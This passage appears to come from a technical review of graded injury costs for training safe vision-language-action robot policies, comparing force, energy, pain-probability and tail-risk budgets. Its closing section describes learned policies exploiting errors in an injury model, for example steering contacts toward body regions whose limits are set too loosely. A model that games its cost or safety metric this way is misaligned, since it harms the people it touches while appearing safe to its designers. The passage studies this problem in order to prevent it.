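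Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, come closer to a graded cost. In most of their navigation tests, a vision-language model scores each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. They combine the scores into a safety margin, which is positive when the robot is safe. A critic network estimates the lowest margin the robot will reach later. Training optimises only task performance where that estimate is safe, and only safety elsewhere. They report an average cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's, although the reductions in their main results table average about 47%.

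They also tested replacing the graded score with a binary collision signal, which is the most direct evidence here on whether grading helps a VLA.

| Task | Success, binary / graded | Cost, binary / graded |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, cluttered room | 31% / 54% | 2.8 / 6.9 |
| Navigation in a home | 65% / 68% | 1.6 / 1.4 |
| Fetching in a home | 60% / 49% | 7.1 / 5.5 |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 25% / 45% | 1.2 / 3.5 |

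Grading improved both success and cost only for navigation in a home, and only slightly. In two other tasks it made the robot much more successful but also more than doubled the cost. These results support grading more as a way to keep a policy useful than as a way to make it safe. The scores also don't measure injury, since a camera image can show that a robot is touching something but not how hard.

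*VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small policy to adjust its movements around obstacles, with a flat penalty of 1 for a collision. In six simulated settings with obstacles, an average of 53% of runs succeeded without a collision, compared with 24% for the best alternative. The paper leaves safety objectives related to contact and force to future work.

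None of these four methods uses a quantity tied to human injury. Fan and colleagues come closest, because their contact limit of 200 newtons stands in for the limits in ISO/TS 15066, though their scenes contain no people. They trained π0.5 for safety on 607 pairs of successful runs, one safe and one unsafe in each pair, so the training ignored how severe a violation was. The average severity score over all runs fell from 0.107 to 0.060, mostly because there were fewer violations. Among the unsafe runs, average severity fell only from about 0.71 to 0.65.

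### A hundred taps or one hard blow

The natural starting point for a graded cost is the load ratio, $x$, which is the load on a body region divided by the limit for that region. Suppose the load is the peak force of a brief blow to the hand, for which ISO/TS 15066 allows 280 newtons. A blow of 140 newtons then has a ratio of 0.5. A designer could turn this ratio into a cost in at least four ways:

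$$x,\qquad \max(0,\,x-1),\qquad x^k,\qquad p(\text{pain or injury}).$$

The simplest cost is the ratio $x$ of the measured value to its limit. Another is the excess, $\max(0,x-1)$, which is zero up to the limit and then rises. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes a cost of this shape that grows as a simulated robot rises above a height limit. Raising the ratio to a power $k>1$ gives hard blows more weight. The cost can also be the probability of injury, taken from a curve fitted to data.

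The choice among these costs can change which of two policies scores better. Suppose a tapping policy touches a person's hand 100 times per episode at 0.3 of the limit, or 84 newtons. A striking policy hits a hand once in every 100 episodes, at three times the limit, or 840 newtons, and touches nobody in the other 99. The table gives the average total cost per episode. The pain row uses the Fraunhofer curve for a brief blow to the back of the hand.

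| Cost of each contact | Tapping policy | Striking policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, $x$ | 30 | 0.03 |
| Square, $x^2$ | 9 | 0.09 |
| Fourth power, $x^4$ | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Sixth power, $x^6$ | 0.07 | 7.3 |
| Excess, $\max(0,x-1)$ | 0 | 0.02 |
| Probability of pain | 4.1 | 0.01 |

Training on the summed ratio would favour the striking policy by a factor of 1,000, while training on the excess would favour the tapping policy. Transferred energy, the most convenient metric for training, produces the squared ratio as its cost in the spring model, so it would also favour the striking policy, by a factor of 100.

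The tapping policy looks better for most people, so the summed ratio, the squared ratio and the pain probability all rank the two policies in the wrong order. The taps would be painless for about 96% of people. In early findings from the Fraunhofer group, bruising and swelling started at about three times the pain limits, and some clamped cadaver fingers broke at less than 840 newtons. Under the other policy, a robot that completed 50 episodes a day would deliver such a blow every second day on average.

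A higher power corrects the order, but in this example it must exceed 4. With 1,000 taps per episode, it would have to exceed 5. A power chosen for a short handover could therefore give the wrong order for a long bed bath.

### Where the excess should start

The excess gives the right order here, but it assigns zero cost to every contact below the limit, including a blow at 0.99 of the limit, which would hurt about 80% of people on the same pain curve. It also wouldn't train the policy to keep a margin below the limit. If the simulator underestimated forces by a third, a contact at 0.95 of the limit in training would be at about 1.4 times the limit on the real robot.

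Measuring the excess from a lower force fixes part of this. With a threshold of 108 newtons for the hand, about 10% of people would feel pain at the force where the cost begins. The taps in the example would still have zero cost.

Another option is to add a small cost below the limit, such as the ratio multiplied by a weight. In the example, the taps are so numerous that any weight above about 1/1,500 gives the striking policy the lower total cost again. Separate budgets avoid this problem. One could limit the total discomfort in an episode and the other the excess load, so that fewer taps could never offset a blow.

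Squaring the excess over the limit gives one severe blow a higher cost than several milder blows with the same total excess. Without squaring, one blow at three times the limit has the same cost as two blows at twice the limit, but with squaring, the single blow has a cost of 4 and the pair has a total cost of 2.

### Pain and fractures on one scale

Pain and fracture need separate curves, because the pain curve is nearly flat at the forces where bones begin to break. A designer who wants a single cost then has to add the two probabilities with weights:

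$$c=w_{\text{pain}}\,p_{\text{pain}}+w_{\text{injury}}\,p_{\text{injury}} .$$

Injury scales can't supply these weights because they only rank injuries. Suppose that half of the 840-newton blows cause an injury and the taps cause none. The tapping policy would then get the lower penalty only if one injury counted as much as about 800 painful taps. In the Ohio compensation records, claims with eight or more days off work cost about 57 times as much, on average, as the others. This suggests a much smaller gap between injuries, although payments are an imperfect measure of harm.

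The required weight depends heavily on how the designer counts pain. Most of the spread in the pain curve comes from differences between people, so the average of 4.1 painful taps per episode arises because roughly 4% of people find nearly every tap painful. If the cost counts each episode as painful or not, the tapping policy scores 0.04 and the striking policy 0.01. An injury then needs to count only about six times as much as a painful episode, a weight few people would dispute.

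Counting this way is reasonable for brief, separate contacts, though it would understate the harm of hurting someone for an hour. For injury, the argument for using the worst contact in an episode is stronger, because a bone breaks when a single load exceeds its strength, and light taps don't add up to a fracture.

Summing a cost over time steps also penalizes brief harms too lightly. Fan and colleagues found that in tabletop tasks, forces above their limit typically lasted a single control step, while objects the robot pushed out of place stayed there for 40 steps or more. With a cost of 1 per step, moving a cup would count at least 40 times as much as a violent collision.

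If the cost uses only the highest ratio in each episode, the number of taps no longer matters, and the exponent needed to rank the two policies correctly drops from above 4 to above 2. But averaging over episodes still favors the striking policy, because its average peak is 0.03, compared with 0.3 for the tapping policy.

Separate budgets for pain, skin injury and fracture would again avoid some of these weights. Designers would not have to decide how many bruises equal a broken finger, though they would still have to decide how many broken fingers per million episodes are acceptable. SafeVLA's problem formulation allows a different budget for each kind of cost, but its training procedure adds the five kinds together and adjusts a single penalty multiplier.

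### Budgets for rare events

An average budget can permit rare but severe blows, and Li and colleagues point out that the consequences of a robot's unsafe actions can be irreversible. A tail-based budget instead limits the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%. This quantity is called the conditional value at risk. For an episode cost $C$ and a share $\alpha$ of worst episodes, it equals

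$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_z\left\{z+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-z)\big]\right\}.$$

Here $z$ is a threshold that training can adjust along with the policy. At the minimum, $z$ equals the cost that a share $\alpha$ of episodes exceed. The formula has the same form as the excess cost but applies to whole episodes.

With the peak ratio as the cost, the worst 5% of episodes average 0.3 for the tapping policy and 0.6 for the striking policy, which correctly gives the striking policy the higher cost. For the worst 10%, the two averages are equal. The summed ratio reverses the order even for the worst 1%, which average 30 for the tapping policy and 3 for the striking policy. A tail budget therefore can't correct a cost that adds up light contacts, and with the peak ratio it works only if the tail is narrow enough.

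A quantile can also miss the cumulative effect of repeated light contacts if it is applied only to the worst moment. Pagliarani and colleagues define a safety margin as one minus the load ratio, and extend it to pressure, transferred energy and acceleration. Before acting, the robot predicts a lower quantile of the smallest margin that would follow, which is the margin at the worst moment. It acts only if this value is positive, and otherwise switches to a fallback.

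However, a 5% quantile over whole episodes of the example gives a margin of 0.7 for the tapping policy and 1 for the striking policy, because the striking policy touches nobody in 99% of episodes. The margin drops to −2 for the blow only when the quantile is below 1%. A quantile also doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are, so a 4% chance of a blow at ten times the limit would pass with a 5% quantile. The rule suits a robot that has to decide whether to act, but a tail average is better for training.

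ShieldVLA's critic has a related weakness because it averages the lowest margin in each run across random outcomes. With Pagliarani and colleagues' margin, the striking policy would average about 0.97 and the tapping policy 0.7, so the critic would rate the striking policy as safer.

Rare blows are also hard to train on. Zhang and colleagues ran 32 simulations in parallel. If each contributed one episode to an update, a batch would contain no blow 72% of the time, and the weight on the cost would fall after most updates even though the policy was still dangerous. A designer would need about 300 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one blow.

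The practical remedy is to create dangerous situations deliberately. Zhang and colleagues built hazards into some of their training scenes. When they trained in simple one-room scenes without those hazards, the cost was nearly three times as high, and the success rate fell from 87% to 65%. For injuries, the simulated person could reach into the robot's path or brace a hand against a table much more often than real people do. If this made blows 20 times as common, the designer would have to divide the cost of each blow by 20 before comparing the average with a budget meant for normal use.

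*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports a simple measure that helps with evaluation, the share of episodes whose cost exceeds four times the budget. In simulated driving in dense traffic, adding feedback from a vision-language model cut this share from 32% to 19%. But 29% of episodes with the feedback had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5% without it, so part of the improvement may have come from driving less.

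### How the metrics compare

The table rates each metric against the four demands on a good cost. Joint angle is the measure that the patient-rolling policy used.

| Metric | Varies at working speeds | Ranks contacts by harm | Easy to compute in training | Tied to human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIC | barely, below 2 m/s | poorly: low for a broken jaw, near zero for slow clamping | fairly, with a collision model | indirectly, through car-crash data |
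| Peak force | yes | well, for blunt contact with one body region | fairly, with a tissue spring or collision model | yes: volunteers for pain, cadavers for fractures |
| Pressure | yes | partly: covers small contact areas, but no fixed value predicted pain across probe sizes | no, needs the contact area | yes, but the main studies disagree |
| Transferred energy | yes | like force for blunt contact, but ignores shape | yes | only through the force limits |
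| Tissue damage | yes for sharp tools, rarely for blunt ones | well, for the three tested shapes | yes, from a lookup table | weakly: animal tissue |
| Pain probability | yes, until nearly everyone feels pain | well for pain, poorly for injury | as for force | yes, the most direct |
| Joint angle | yes | roughly | yes | only to the range of healthy joints |

No metric meets all four requirements. Peak force comes closest for blunt contact, and it can provide both a pain probability as the cost of light contacts and a squared excess as the cost of hard ones. Transferred energy gives the same ranking and is easier to compute, so a designer could calculate the energy and convert it to a force. Costs for sharp tools need to use the energy limits from the tissue tests. HIC is worth computing only for fast machines and for falls in which a head hits the floor.

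### The case for grading

The best argument for a graded injury cost is that a policy can make contact milder in many ways that a collision count doesn't measure. It can slow down near a hand, choose a posture with less effective mass, or touch someone with a padded forearm instead of a metal joint. A policy doesn't learn these habits from a safety filter or a penalty of 1 per collision, and results from Fan and colleagues suggest that it learns little of this from safe-or-unsafe labels.

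There is also evidence that VLAs keep what they learn from a cost when the task goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave their policies instructions that were almost impossible to carry out. The average cost during these failures was 72 for the FLaRe policy and 2.2 for the SafeVLA policy. A robot that fails near a person should fail gently, and training with a cost seems able to achieve that, at least for collisions with furniture.

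An injury model can be useful without being exact. A simulator that overestimates every force on the hand by 40% still ranks an 84-newton tap below an 840-newton blow. The data are also best for mild, blunt contact, which is what a care robot will cause most often. ContactRL shows that a crude force term can make a simulated robot touch a hand more gently.

### How a policy could exploit the injury model

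The most serious objection is that training exploits the injury model's errors. When an engineer applies a faulty limit, the error has a fixed size, but a policy trained against that limit for millions of steps will tend to move its contacts to wherever the error is largest.

The published limits are already inconsistent enough for this to happen. ISO/TS 15066 allows a brief blow of 280 newtons to the hand and 440 to the thigh. Imagine that a robot in a narrow kitchen can't avoid bumping into someone with 350 newtons, but can choose where. The ratio of force to limit is 1.25 for the hand and 0.80 for the thigh, so an excess cost would teach the robot to hit the thigh, which carries no penalty. The Fraunhofer tests support limits of about 250 newtons for the hand and 220 for the thigh. Under those limits, the ratios are 1.4 and 1.6, so the policy would have learned to choose the more painful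 option.

Learned costs have the same weakness. SafeDojo's safety network distinguished unsafe steps from safe ones well on recordings not used to train it, and at the chosen checkpoint the predicted cost was half the budget. Yet on the layouts used in training, about one in six successful runs involved a collision. SafeDojo says that meeting the budget in the world model doesn't show that the robot will meet it in use. Pagliarani and colleagues similarly say that any guarantee from force limits depends on the contact and injury models behind it.

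To make this kind of exploitation harder, a designer could train on the higher of two ratios, one from each set of limits. In the kitchen example, this would make the hand the lower-cost choice. The designer could then score the finished policy with an injury model that was not used in training. If the policy looked much safer under the training model, it would probably have learned to exploit that model's errors. Outside the range of the experiments, a fixed high cost would be safer than an extrapolated curve.

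A policy can also lower any injury cost by avoiding people, so a robot that washes or lifts someone needs a reward for making contact. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* rewards forces between 5 and 50 newtons at each intended contact.

Finally, *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft objective, which is a good reason to keep a filter as well as a graded cost. The objections are strongest for serious injury, where data are scarce and a policy that exploits one error in the metric could maim someone. For pain from blunt contact, the same error would more often cause soreness, and researchers can check the curves on volunteers.
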